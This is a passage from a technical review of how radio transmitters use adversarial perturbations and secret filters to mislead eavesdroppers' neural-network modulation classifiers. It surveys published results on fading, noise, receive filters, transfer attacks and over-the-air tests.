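Perturbing a signal also changes the size of its peaks. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, applied a small FGSM step to BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM signals. The I and Q values looked almost the same afterwards, but the amplitude changed more visibly, and the distribution of the peak-to-average power ratio shifted for all four schemes. Their statistical test doesn't show whether the ratio rose or fell. If the peaks grow, the transmitter has to reduce its power to keep the amplifier out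 of compression, or the signal will be distorted.

Amplifier distortion can influence a modulation classifier. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a network that learned to treat this distortion as a hidden trigger after an attacker tampered with its training data. That is a different kind of attack, but it shows that a network can detect the distortion.

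Converter precision is probably a smaller problem. The eavesdropper's analog-to-digital converter rounds every voltage to the nearest fixed level, and Flowers and colleagues point out that this could turn a smooth range of perturbations into discrete steps. At an SPR of 20 dB and average signal power 1, FGSM moves each I and Q value by 0.071. An 8-bit converter covering the range from −3 to 3 has steps of 0.023, so the perturbation spans about three steps. Rounding matters more when the eavesdropper records a wide band that includes a much stronger signal. If that signal is 40 dB stronger, the converter has to cover a range 100 times as wide, and even 12 bits give steps of 0.15, twice the size of the perturbation. Rounding then acts much like added noise, although later filtering removes much of it.

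### Fading on the transmitter's own path

Fading is the change in a signal's strength and phase when it travels by several routes, some of them moving. A radio sending 100,000 symbols a second at 8 samples per symbol fills a slice of 128 samples in 0.16 milliseconds. At a carrier frequency of 300 MHz, the channel to a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second hardly changes in that time. If the echoes' delays are also short, fading multiplies the whole slice by a single complex number, which scales it and rotates its phase. The classifier's input stage usually removes the scaling, leaving only the rotation.

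A perturbation that raises the classifier's loss for an upright constellation may do little for the same constellation rotated by 70°, because the gradient of the loss is different there. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues addressed this by giving the sample signals random phases while they built a universal perturbation. They found this step critical for success over a physical channel. The transmitter does it beforehand, so it adds no work during transmission.

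Longer echoes rotate the signal and also mix several transmitted samples into each received one. Suppose an echo arrives one sample late at half strength. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε shrinks to half its size, while a slowly changing signal grows by half, so the SPR rises by nearly 10 dB. An echo of the opposite sign would have the reverse effect, so the sender can't know in advance whether reflections will help or hurt. At 800,000 samples a second, a one-sample delay corresponds to a detour of 375 metres, which is plausible in hills or between large buildings.

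Simulations of a self-protecting transmitter mostly leave out these effects. Hameed and colleagues used a channel with Gaussian noise only, and Flowers and colleagues added frequency errors but not fading. The better-known results on fading come from the reverse case, in which a third party sends the perturbation.

### Designing for a known channel

Kim and colleagues simulated a third party whose perturbation is subject to path loss, random shadowing and Rayleigh fading, a standard model for channels with many reflections and no direct path. The target was the 2016 network, at an SNR of 10 dB. A perturbation designed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect at low PNR, because it arrived too weak and at the wrong phases.

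They compared several ways of including the channel in the design. The obvious way is to divide each sample of the perturbation by the channel's effect on it, so that the perturbation arrives in the intended shape, but this wastes power on the samples that fade most. If the channel passes one sample at full amplitude and cuts another to a tenth, the third party has to put 99% of its power into the faded sample to make the two arrive equal. Both then arrive at only a tenth of the amplitude that the good sample would have had with all the power.

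Their best method multiplies by the channel's complex conjugate instead. This corrects the phase but puts the power where the channel is strong. In the same example, 99% of the power goes into the good sample, which arrives at nearly full amplitude. The received perturbation no longer has the ideal proportions, but it is far stronger and misled the classifier much more often than the one produced by dividing by the channel.

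Knowing the exact channel helped the attacker more than knowing the exact signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 sample signals and the exact channel worked better than one calculated for the exact signal with only a statistical description of the channel. To calculate the second perturbation, Kim and colleagues drew many random channels from the distribution, calculated a perturbation for each, and took the direction they had most in common. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) also relies on the channel's distribution, but uses a generative network to produce a universal perturbation.

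A self-protecting transmitter can probably know its channel to the eavesdropper only statistically, because radios normally measure a channel from signals that the other side sends, and an eavesdropper that only listens sends none. The transmitter also has less need to know the channel when the signal and perturbation travel together, because the channel cannot rotate one relative to the other. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* summarises earlier work as showing that perturbations are ineffective when their design leaves out fading, but Kim and colleagues showed this for a perturbation that travels separately from the signal.

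Their model is also harsh because it gives each of the 128 samples its own fading coefficient. If these coefficients vary independently, they scramble the perturbation much more thoroughly than a slowly changing channel would. In other simulations, fading weakened the attack less. In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) simulated a third party jamming a classifier that identified 24 modulation schemes with 60% accuracy. The jamming cut accuracy to about a third of its original level without fading, and to about half with Rayleigh fading at high SNR. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) reports that perturbations still worked under two fading models and other simulated impairments, though the channel weakened them. Its targets were links in which neural networks replace the modulator and demodulator,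 so the result applies only loosely to modulation classifiers.

### Noise at the eavesdropper

Noise in the eavesdropper's receiver affects every perturbation. A perturbation consists of hundreds of small changes that match the slopes of the classifier's loss at one particular signal. Noise alters that signal, so some of the slopes change sign and the corresponding changes no longer help mislead the classifier. The stronger the noise relative to the perturbation, the more the signal is altered and the fewer changes still help.

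Flowers and colleagues examined this in single signals. They perturbed one BPSK slice at an SPR of 10 dB, enough to mislead the 2016 network without noise, then added fresh noise 1,000 times at each noise level. At an SNR of 17 dB, where the noise had a fifth of the perturbation's power, the network classified the slice correctly in about a quarter of the trials. At 13 dB, where the noise had half the perturbation's power, BPSK had the highest average score.

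For a QPSK slice, the network's scores became erratic at the same noise levels, but the wrong label still scored highest. Flowers and colleagues saw no such sensitivity for the 8PSK and 16-QAM slices. These are single examples, but their larger tests also showed that noise can restore accuracy. Noise made evasion less successful for three of the four schemes, most clearly for BPSK.

Sandler and colleagues compared three kinds of perturbation in simulation, adding the noise afterwards: PGD, calculated for each signal; a universal pattern; and a compromise with one pattern per modulation scheme, which a radio can store and load whenever it changes scheme. PGD still misled the classifier when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. With enough noise, the two stored kinds had no effect beyond that of the noise itself. This is a practical problem because only the stored patterns tolerate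 timing errors and can be applied in real time.

Evasion is therefore most useful against an eavesdropper that receives a clear signal, for example one close to the transmitter. If the eavesdropper has poor reception, noise masks the perturbation, but the classifier is unreliable anyway. Flowers and colleagues suggest that against such an eavesdropper the transmitter may do better to lower its power or aim its antenna away. The range in between, around an SNR of 10 dB, is difficult for the transmitter because the classifier works well there and the noise is strong enough to undo part of the perturbation.

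### The receive filter

Almost every receiver first filters a signal to remove noise and neighbouring transmissions. Pulse shaping confines the signal to a narrow band, so a filter of that width keeps the signal and rejects the rest.

A gradient perturbation isn't confined to this band, because the usual optimisation problem doesn't constrain frequency. The best change for one sample can be the opposite of the best change for the next, and FGSM makes these jumps as abrupt as possible because it keeps only the signs of the gradient. A sequence that jumps irregularly has energy at all frequencies, and Wen and colleagues found that the energy of such perturbations was spread evenly across the recorded band.

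A filter removes more of the perturbation when the recording covers a much wider band than the signal. With pulse shaping like that in most of these experiments, a signal of 100,000 symbols a second fills 135 kHz. At 8 samples per symbol, the recording covers 800 kHz, so a matching filter would remove about 83% of an evenly spread perturbation and raise the SPR by 7.7 dB. At 2 samples per symbol, the recording covers 200 kHz, and the filter would remove only about a third.

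#### Shaping the perturbation's spectrum

DelVecchio and colleagues designed their spectral deception loss to keep a trained network's perturbation inside the signal's band, where a filter cannot remove it. Staying in band also avoids an odd-looking spectrum that could alert the eavesdropper. Penalising the perturbation's total power preserved the spectrum's shape only when it was the sole training objective. Power spilled out of the band again once the network also had to evade the classifier and keep the message readable.

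Their spectral penalty makes the signal harder for the intended receiver to decode. With weights of 0.5 on evasion, 0.2 on communication and 0.3 on the spectrum, the Huber version of the penalty, which kept the perturbation closest to the signal's band, gave QPSK a much higher bit error rate than the squared-difference version. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 lowered the error rate but weakened the evasion, and the spectrum stayed much the same.

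The penalty compares the perturbation with the signal, so it is smallest when the perturbation is a copy of the signal. A copy would make the transmission stronger without disguising it. That may be why a network trained on squared differences alone left the error rate at its theoretical value. DelVecchio and colleagues never put a filter in front of the classifier, so their spectra suggest but don't prove that the perturbation would survive one.

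#### The dual-domain method

Wen and colleagues did test filters, in October 2025. Their method starts from PGD and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change:

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + (ε/10) · sign( H · ∇ₓL )

Here H is the filter that the transmitter expects the eavesdropper to use, and it constrains the perturbation in frequency. To constrain the perturbation in time, Wen and colleagues scale their heat map of influential samples to between 0 and 1 and delete the perturbation wherever the map is below 0.6.

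The signals came from HisarMod2019.1, a public dataset with 2 samples per symbol. Without a filter, all five methods had fooling rates above 90% at an SPR of 20 dB. The table shows the results with a filter 135 kHz wide. Its last column gives the approximate share of the perturbation's power that the filter removed, calculated from the SPRs that Wen and colleagues report.

| Method | Fooling rate after the filter | Perturbation power removed |
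|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.1% | 31% |
| Minimum-power method | 44.1% | 29% |
| PGD | 44.6% | 27% |
| C&W | 45.3% | 25% |
| Dual-domain method | 90.2% | 6% |

The filter removed less than a third of the power of the four ordinary perturbations, but their fooling rates fell by half. Lost power alone can hardly explain this, since the SPR rose by less than 2 dB. The part outside the band must have misled the classifier more than its share of the power would suggest, perhaps because the training signals contained only noise there and the network had never learned to ignore anything else. At 8 samples per symbol, where a filter removes far more, ordinary perturbations would probably fool the classifier even less often.

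The dual-domain perturbation lost almost nothing. The remaining 6% probably comes from the sign function and the deletions, which both reintroduce sharp edges after the filtering. The average fooling rate stayed between 87.9% and 90.2% across four common filter types and widths of 135, 145 and 155 kHz, so the result did not depend on guessing the filter exactly.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The transmitter knew the classifier, and the signals had an SNR of 18 dB, the cleanest in the dataset. Some signals contained simulated fading, but Wen and colleagues added the perturbation afterwards, so it never passed through a channel. They leave fading to future work. They also give no results for filtered signals without a perturbation. Filtering alone can change the answer of a classifier trained on unfiltered signals, so the filter, rather than the perturbation, may have caused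 some of the remaining errors.

### Errors in tuning and slicing

The eavesdropper has to estimate the transmission's frequency and timing, and the small errors in its estimates happen to protect it.

A typical detector finds a transmission's frequency by dividing the band into bins and looking for those with unusual energy. With 512 bins, the estimate can be wrong by half a bin, or about 0.1% of the sampling rate. An error of that size rotates the signal's phase by 46° over 128 samples, so a perturbation that fits the start of the slice no longer fits the end.

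Flowers and colleagues tested a network trained with frequency errors of up to 1%, which classified unperturbed signals well throughout that range. On perturbed signals, the smallest error they tried, 0.1%, raised the network's accuracy by about 10% at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB. A classifier trained to tolerate mistuning therefore resists perturbations somewhat better when it is slightly mistuned.

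Timing errors arise just as easily. Detectors often find the start of a transmission by adding up the energy in a frequency range until the total crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. An eavesdropper may also skip parts of a signal when its computer can't keep up, or classify overlapping slices and average the answers. Late detection, skipping and overlapping all shift the eavesdropper's slices relative to those the transmitter used to calculate the perturbation.

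At an SPR of 12 dB, starting the slice four samples late raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. Four samples is half a symbol, and Flowers and colleagues noticed that the changes in their BPSK example were most apparent around the symbol positions, as if the network had learned something about symbol timing. A shift probably moves many of the changes to places where they no longer raise the loss. Mixing two perturbations can't be the main cause, because only four of the 128 samples then belong to the next perturbation. Shifts of more than eight samples, a full symbol, didn't weaken the attack any further. The shifts barely affected accuracy on unperturbed signals.

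The transmitter can account for both kinds of error by averaging over them when designing the perturbation, as Sandler and colleagues did with phase. The resulting perturbation is not perfectly suited to any one alignment, so it needs more power for the same effect.

### Tests with real radios

In 2019, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller wrote that it was unclear whether such perturbations would still work over the air. In 2022, Sandler and colleagues, working under a US Navy contract, reported what they believed was the first over-the-air demonstration against a modulation classifier. They used two software-defined radios, in which a computer does most of the signal processing, and transmitted at 5 GHz across a room, over 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres). One test at 16 feet had no line of sight.

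The perturbations still misled the classifier after transmission. The classifier's accuracy was 5.4% lower on clean signals received at 4 feet than on simulated ones, and 3.7% lower on perturbed signals, so the channel did not help the classifier recover. Across the range of distances, the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1% for both clean and perturbed signals. Neither Gaussian noise of the same strength as the perturbation nor the perturbation's own values in shuffled order lowered accuracy much, which confirms that the perturbation's pattern mattered and not just its power. At an SPR of 14 dB, the perturbation raised the average bit error rate by less than 1% compared with equally strong noise.

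In another test, one radio sent the perturbation while the other sent and received the signals on separate antennas, with random delays between the two transmissions. The perturbation lost only a moderate part of its effect. Over a few metres with a direct path, the channel does little more than scale and rotate the perturbation, and Sandler and colleagues had already allowed for rotation. This may explain why their result differs from that of Kim and colleagues, whose third party failed when it ignored the channel.

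The experiment left out most of what damages a perturbation. The dataset signals had SNRs above 25 dB, so noise had little effect. A cable linked the radios' clocks to prevent frequency errors. Without it, a clock difference of two parts per million would have put the radios 10 kHz apart at 5 GHz. That is 0.1% of the 10 MHz band in use, the same size of error that Flowers and colleagues found harmful. Sandler and colleagues also did not describe any filter matched to the signal's band in front of the classifier.

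Restuccia and colleagues also used real radios, but to mislead a network that identifies individual transmitters by their hardware, not one that classifies modulation. The network correctly identified five nominally identical radios 59% of the time. When other radios replayed exact recordings of those five, it attributed the replays to the original radios only 30% of the time, because the replayed signals had passed through a different channel and different hardware. A small filter network that adjusted the waveform according to the classifier's output, received over the air, raised this to 97%. An eavesdropper would not normally provide that feedback. Sandler and colleagues' evidence that a modulation classifier can be misled by radio extends only to 16 feet, and they left longer distances to future work.

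## Misleading a classifier the transmitter has never seen

Most of the perturbations described so far came from a transmitter with a copy of the eavesdropper's classifier. A military transmitter will rarely have one, so it has to rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation that misleads a surrogate classifier to mislead other classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines a strict form of this approach in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate but cannot access the target's weights or gradients or send it test inputs.

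### Why a perturbation can transfer

For a small perturbation of size r, the eavesdropper's loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ r · ‖∇L‖ · cos φ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the eavesdropper's loss, and φ is the angle between that gradient and the direction the transmitter chose. With a copy of the classifier, the transmitter can make cos φ equal to 1. If a surrogate gives a direction with cos φ = 0.5, the transmitter needs twice the amplitude, or 6 dB more power, for the same effect. Even with a poor surrogate, where cos φ = 0.25, it needs only about 12 dB more power, compared with 24 dB for random noise.

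Different classifiers might have similar gradients for either of two reasons. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a review of machine learning for radio, argues that perturbations must change something inherent in the signal, because very different kinds of classifiers fail on them. Maroto and colleagues' evidence that a network relies on accidental regularities in its training data suggests instead that classifiers trained on the same data learn the same regularities. A signal's inherent properties are the same for every eavesdropper, but a transmitter can exploit the accidental regularities of a public dataset only against an eavesdropper whose classifier was trained on similar data.

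### What the transmitter has to guess

To build a good surrogate, the transmitter has to guess which modulation labels the eavesdropper's classifier can output. Suppose a perturbation makes the surrogate label 16-QAM as 64-QAM. If the eavesdropper's classifier has no 64-QAM label, the same perturbation may be too small to produce even the nearest wrong label.

The transmitter also has to guess the input length. If it designs each perturbation for 128 samples but the classifier takes 1,024, the classifier will receive eight perturbations in a row, and the transmitter never calculated their combined effect. The eavesdropper's preprocessing matters at least as much. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a filter halved the fooling rates of the ordinary methods, which did not account for it, even though the transmitter knew the classifier exactly. The eavesdropper might also resample the signal or convert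 it to a spectrum. The classifier's training data may contain noise, fading and hardware distortions that the transmitter's data lack.

The eavesdropper's filter is easier to guess than the rest of its system, because the transmitter knows its own bandwidth. The transmitter can also use a published classifier as its surrogate, but the eavesdropper's classifier may be unpublished and unlike any published one.

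Normally the transmitter can't correct a bad guess, because an eavesdropper that only listens sends nothing back. The transmitter can't tell whether the deception worked or the eavesdropper is reading every message. *The RFML Ecosystem* says that a radio using machine learning might give away acknowledgement messages and transmission decisions, which could help someone improve a perturbation over time, but a passive eavesdropper provides neither.

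The transmitter can test its perturbations in advance by training several classifiers, calculating perturbations on some and trying them on the rest. This shows how well the perturbations transfer among its own classifiers, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all share, such as omitting a filter that the eavesdropper's receiver uses.

### A surrogate with the same architecture

Hameed and colleagues tested transfer with the same eight modulation schemes and perturbation size (about 7% of the signal's energy) as in their white-box experiments. They trained a separate surrogate classifier, with the same architecture as the eavesdropper's, on signals without channel noise and used it to calculate the perturbations.

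Both the black-box and white-box perturbations began to work at an SNR of about −5 dB, and at medium SNRs they reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy by similar amounts. As the SNR rose further, the white-box perturbations became more effective and the black-box ones quickly fell behind.

Noise may explain this pattern. At medium SNRs, it probably destroys the part of a white-box perturbation that depends on one network's exact decision boundaries, leaving a coarser disturbance that the transmitter can also find using a surrogate. With little noise, the exact fit to the network matters. A mismatch in training data is a less likely cause, because both the surrogate and the eavesdropper's high-SNR classifiers trained on nearly clean signals. The pattern is a problem for the transmitter, which most needs to deceive an eavesdropper that receives a clear signal.

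The test was also easy because the surrogate had the same architecture, input length and list of modulation schemes as the eavesdropper's classifier, and was trained on signals from the same generator. Hameed and colleagues describe the test as a case in which the transmitter lacks the exact classifier but has a similar one or knows the training method. A transmitter with a worse surrogate would still use 7% of its power on the perturbation and cause errors at its own receiver, but it would mislead the eavesdropper less often.

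*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports a similar test on a transformer, a network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. The perturbations came from two surrogate transformers with different size settings. PGD perturbations ten times weaker than the noise gave the unprotected target an error rate of about 36%, whichever surrogate they came from. That rate includes any mistakes the target would have made without a perturbation. The study calls this transfer between architectures, although the target and both surrogates were transformers.

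In *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks reduced accuracy under both white-box and black-box conditions, and that iterative methods usually reduced it more than one-step methods.

### Classifiers with hand-made features

Hameed and colleagues also tested an eavesdropper that used a decision tree on hand-designed statistical features. A tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for PGD to follow. Hameed and colleagues do not state which classifier they used to compute the gradients for this test. It was most likely a neural network, in which case this was also a test of transfer.

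The perturbed signals misled the tree too. Its accuracy was lower than the neural network's at most SNRs and about the same at some high ones, so an eavesdropper would have gained nothing by replacing its network with this tree. The tree may be the weaker classifier on slices of only 128 samples even without the perturbation, so the comparison doesn't show that the perturbation reduced the tree's accuracy more.

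*Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) reports a more explicit test, in which classifiers based on conventional machine learning were equally vulnerable to perturbations generated using a deep neural network. *The RFML Ecosystem* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with similar losses of accuracy for support vector machines, decision trees and random forests. This result is its basis for arguing that perturbations disturb something inherent in the signal.

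The evidence does not fully support that argument. Support vector machines and random forests can work on raw samples as well as on engineered features, so fooling them does not by itself show that a perturbation disturbs the features. Classifiers trained on one dataset may also rely on the same accidental patterns in it. Still, the result is evidence that an eavesdropper cannot escape deception just by avoiding neural networks.

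### From raw samples to frequencies

Changing the form of the classifier's input can weaken transfer considerably. Sahay, Brinton and Love tested this in *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* by training pairs of networks with the same architecture. One network in each pair took I/Q samples, and the other took their discrete Fourier transform, which gives the amplitude and phase of each frequency in the slice.

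The experiment used 24,000 slices of 128 samples at an SNR of 18 dB, divided equally among CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK. Perturbations were calculated against the I/Q network, and both networks received the same perturbed signals. The convolutional pair had the following accuracy at the strongest setting:

| Perturbation | I/Q input | Frequency input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.92% | 99.19% |
| FGSM | 23.58% | 76.81% |
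| BIM, ten steps | 20.56% | 73.47% |

Sahay and colleagues give the perturbation's strength as 2% of the signal's power, an SPR of 17 dB. The formula they print would give an SPR of 34 dB, which would mean a weaker perturbation.

The frequency network still mislabelled about a quarter of the signals, so the perturbations transferred, but far less than in Hameed and colleagues' medium-SNR results. The network correctly classified most CPFSK and GFSK signals and mainly confused PAM4 with QPSK.

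The advantage varied widely by architecture. The next table gives the average gain in accuracy from using frequencies, in percentage points, across all perturbation strengths.

| Architecture | Gain under FGSM | Gain under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Convolutional | 38.3 | 42.2 |
| Recurrent | 20.6 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 13.3 | 27.3 |

The Fourier transform is reversible and preserves the ratio of signal power to perturbation power, so it does not remove the perturbation. Any protection must come from the second network having learned different decision boundaries. It is unclear how much of the protection is due to the frequency input, because Sahay and colleagues did not test the perturbations on a second I/Q network. The perturbations might lose some of their effect between any two separately trained networks.

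A transmitter that expects the eavesdropper's network to take frequencies as input can calculate a perturbation against such a network. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient with respect to the samples is the inverse Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the frequencies. The transmitter could also add the gradients of two surrogates, one that takes samples and one that takes frequencies. It is harder to mislead an eavesdropper whose choice of input the transmitter has not foreseen, especially as recent classifiers such as HFEMCNet already combine I/Q samples with a spectrum. Eavesdroppers can also build groups of classifiers designed to stop a perturbation calculated against one classifier from misleading another.

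### Universal perturbations with limited knowledge

With a universal perturbation, the transmitter needs to know less about the signal in each slice. Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* presented such patterns as a black-box method in 2018. These patterns are universal across signals, but not necessarily across classifiers. The transmitter still needs gradients from a network, and must use a surrogate if it doesn't have the eavesdropper's.

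A universal pattern may transfer well because it has to work on many signals, so it cannot depend on the shape of the decision boundary near any one of them. Differences between networks may therefore matter less. But even against a known classifier, a universal pattern is far less effective than a perturbation calculated for each signal, and noise can cancel its effect completely.

### Choosing a better surrogate

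Recent work outside modulation classification offers some guidance on building surrogates. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, published in November 2026, tested links in which neural networks replace the modulator and demodulator. Perturbations built on one network architecture caused errors at receivers with a different one, without being adjusted for the new target. Optimising a perturbation on several surrogates together generally worked at least as well as optimising on each separately and combining the solutions. Using more surrogates helped up to about ten, but going from ten to 14 added little.

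A simple model suggests why. Suppose that half the energy of each classifier's gradient lies in a direction common to all the classifiers and the other half is peculiar to that classifier. Averaging the gradients of K surrogates keeps the common part and cancels much of the rest, which gives

cos φ = 1 / √( 2(1 + 1/K) )

With one surrogate, the cosine is 0.50 and the transmitter needs 6.0 dB more power than it would with the eavesdropper's own classifier. Ten surrogates reduce the extra power to 3.4 dB, and 14 reduce it to 3.3 dB. Adding more surrogates cannot bring it below 3 dB, because part of the eavesdropper's gradient is peculiar to its own classifier. Surrogates that differ in architecture, input or training data would help more than additional copies of one design, because copies share peculiarities that the eavesdropper's classifier may not have.

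It is less clear whether a surrogate should itself be resistant to perturbations. *Defense That Attacks* is subtitled "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers", which is plausible because a hardened classifier may depend less on accidents of its training data. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such advantage among image classifiers that already had some defence. It ranked 68 of them by resistance to white-box perturbations, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and found that the correlations between resistance and success at transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten classifiers, chance alone produces a correlation at least as strong as 0.5, in either direction, about one time in seven, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether defended surrogates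 work better than undefended ones.

According to *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, optimisation-based perturbations generally transfer less well than gradient-based ones because they fit one classifier's decision boundary too closely. An eavesdropper can then identify the radio by using a different classifier. The study's transmitter therefore uses FGSM and PGD, which are gradient-based. Poor transfer is another reason for a transmitter to avoid searching for the weakest perturbation that works.

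*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) used 1,000 signals to test transfer to nine classifiers in radars that adapt to their surroundings. Its method shapes the perturbation to suit how a radar receiver processes signals, and it transferred clearly better than the methods it was compared with. Wen and colleagues' filter-aware perturbations follow a similar principle, so they might also transfer well between modulation classifiers, though Wen and colleagues did not test this.

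The eavesdropper faces uncertainty too. Owfi and colleagues point out that it cannot predict which perturbations its classifier will receive, because there is no limit to the surrogates and methods a sender might use.

### Choosing the wrong label

As DelVecchio's tests showed, causing a particular wrong label often takes a very strong perturbation, even with a copy of the classifier.

The power needed to make a classifier choose a target label depends on how that label relates to the signal's true modulation scheme. *The RFML Ecosystem*, a review, arranges modulation schemes in a hierarchy. It separates analog schemes from digital ones, then divides the digital schemes by whether they carry symbols in frequency, in phase, or in both phase and amplitude. In 2019, Bair, DelVecchio and colleagues used the momentum iterative method to test whether networks learn this grouping. According to the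 review, they found that moving a signal to a label in a different group took more power than moving it to another label in its own group.

The geometry of the I/Q plane helps explain this. The transmitter could turn a 16-QAM signal into valid 64-QAM by shifting every symbol to the nearest 64-QAM point, which requires an SPR of about 14 dB. It could turn QPSK into 8PSK at about 8 dB by rotating each symbol 22.5° in either direction. In both cases every symbol stays closest to its original point, so the intended receiver could still decode the message if noise were low. Double-sideband AM varies only in amplitude, so its samples lie on a straight line. Flattening QPSK onto a line requires a perturbation with half the signal's power, an SPR of 3 dB, and destroys half of the information.

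The hierarchy is only a rough guide to these distances. Turning BPSK into QPSK takes an SPR of about 2 dB, although both are forms of phase-shift keying. A transmitter can often get a false label with less power than a true conversion would need.

Some results don't follow the hierarchy. In Sahay and colleagues' test, where the attack aimed for any wrong label, the I/Q network labeled most perturbed signals PAM4, even though half of the signals were frequency-shift keyed. The network's accuracy of 23.58% was close to PAM4's one-quarter share of the data, so many of its correct answers may have been PAM4 signals whose label the perturbation didn't change.

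Sandler and colleagues tried every pair of true and target labels among 24 modulation schemes. PGD was the most successful method, though its success varied greatly. BPSK was among the easiest schemes to disguise, and 16PSK was among the easiest labels to obtain. The universal pattern and the stored patterns for each scheme were far less effective. Whatever the target, they pushed the classifier towards a few labels, mainly AM with a suppressed carrier and, to a lesser extent, 128-QAM. A transmitter that relies on stored patterns has little control over the false label, and an eavesdropper might notice an unusual number of signals labelled AM.

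Aiming for one particular wrong label should also make transfer harder, because the perturbation has to move the signal into that label's region, which may have a different shape or position in the eavesdropper's classifier than in the surrogate. Causing any error only requires moving the signal out of the correct region, in any direction.

Targeted perturbations can still succeed when the classifier has only a few labels to choose from. Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Morman (2019), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers*, used one network to separate synthetic BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, and another to separate recorded Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee transmissions. Perturbations of limited strength caused a similar share of errors in both networks. On the recorded signals, the targeted perturbations misled the deep classifier but not a classical demodulator. A transmitter wants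 its intended receiver to be similarly unaffected, but this also means that an eavesdropper could check a suspicious label by trying several demodulators.

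## Other ways to disguise the modulation

An added perturbation works even if the intended receiver is an old radio that nobody can modify. If both radios can be modified, or a second emitter can help, other methods are possible, and some require no knowledge of the eavesdropper's classifier.

All of these methods fail if the radio sends the name of its modulation scheme unencrypted, and many protocols state the scheme in the header of each frame. Hoque and Rahbari (2024), in *Deep Learning Models as Moving Targets to Counter Modulation Classification Attacks*, point out that an eavesdropper turns to classification when it cannot read the scheme there. A link that disguises its modulation therefore has to encrypt that field or leave it out.

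### A receiver that removes the perturbation

The simplest change to the receiver is to have it subtract the perturbation. The two radios agree on a universal perturbation δ in advance, the transmitter repeats it continuously, and the receiver removes it before demodulating. Berian, Staab and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification*, identify two difficulties. The receiver has to align its copy of δ with the repeating pattern and estimate how much the channel has weakened the signal. If the true attenuation is α and the estimate is α̂, subtraction leaves a residue of (α − α̂)δ.

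An estimate that is 10% off leaves 1% of the perturbation's power, which would hardly affect a demodulator. The receiver that Berian and colleagues consider is more sensitive because it also has to classify the modulation, which the transmitter changes without notice. In their simulations, the receiver's accuracy fell sharply as the estimate got worse.

A receiver with its own classifier could also leave the perturbation in place. *Secure wireless communication via adversarial machine learning* looks for perturbed signals that the receiver's network labels correctly and the eavesdropper's does not. These signals can be designed before or after the receiver's network is trained.

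### Filtering the signal instead of adding to it

Berian and colleagues propose replacing the added perturbation with a filter. The transmitter sends

x(n) = d₀s(n) + d₁s(n−1) + … + d₄s(n−4)

where s is the original signal and the five taps, d₀ to d₄, are complex numbers that the two radios keep secret. The receiver reverses this with

ŝ(n) = [ x(n) − d₁ŝ(n−1) − … − d₄ŝ(n−4) ] / d₀

Suppose the only taps are 1 and 0.5, and the signal starts with the samples 4 and 2. The transmitter sends 4, then 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The receiver keeps the first value, subtracts half of it from the second and recovers 4 and 2. It doesn't need to synchronize with a pattern, and an unknown attenuation only scales the result.

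The inverse filter feeds its own output back into the calculation, so errors can build up. With taps of 1 and 0.5, a noise error of 1 becomes −0.5 in the next sample, then 0.25, and dies away. With taps of 1 and 2, the same error grows to −2, then 4, then −8, and soon exceeds the signal. The transmitter can therefore use only filters whose inverse is stable.

The transmitter finds the taps by running sample signals through the filter and a copy of the eavesdropper's classifier, then adjusting the taps to increase the classifier's loss. Berian and colleagues tried this with several constraints and with none. Unconstrained taps misled the eavesdropper best, but the inverse was unstable and the receiver failed too. Making the first tap larger than all the others combined guaranteed stability but left the signal too recognisable. The best version adjusted the roots of the filter's polynomial,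 keeping them within the range where the inverse is stable.

#### Comparison with an added perturbation

The simulations limited the transmitter's power and required a minimum SNR at the receiver. When the transmitter had just enough power to meet that minimum, it had none left for a perturbation, and the eavesdropper classified as well as the receiver. The filter still lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy. With more power, the perturbation also became effective, but it used all the spare power, so the receiver's accuracy stayed flat, whereas it rose with the filter.

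Filtering lowers the receiver's SNR, although Berian and colleagues conclude that it does not. In their formula, the inverse filter leaves the noise power unchanged, but the inverse has to amplify the frequencies that the transmitter weakened, and it amplifies the noise there too. For a signal that fills the recorded band evenly, taps in the ratio 1 to 0.5 raise the noise by 2.2 dB. A perturbation at an SPR of 8 dB that the receiver subtracts perfectly lowers the SNR by only 0.6 dB, so the filter's advantage is that the receiver can undo it easily.

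A separate filter for each modulation scheme misled the eavesdropper more often than one filter for all schemes. But it complicates reception, because a receiver that does not yet know the scheme has to try the inverse of every filter.

#### If the eavesdropper learns the filter

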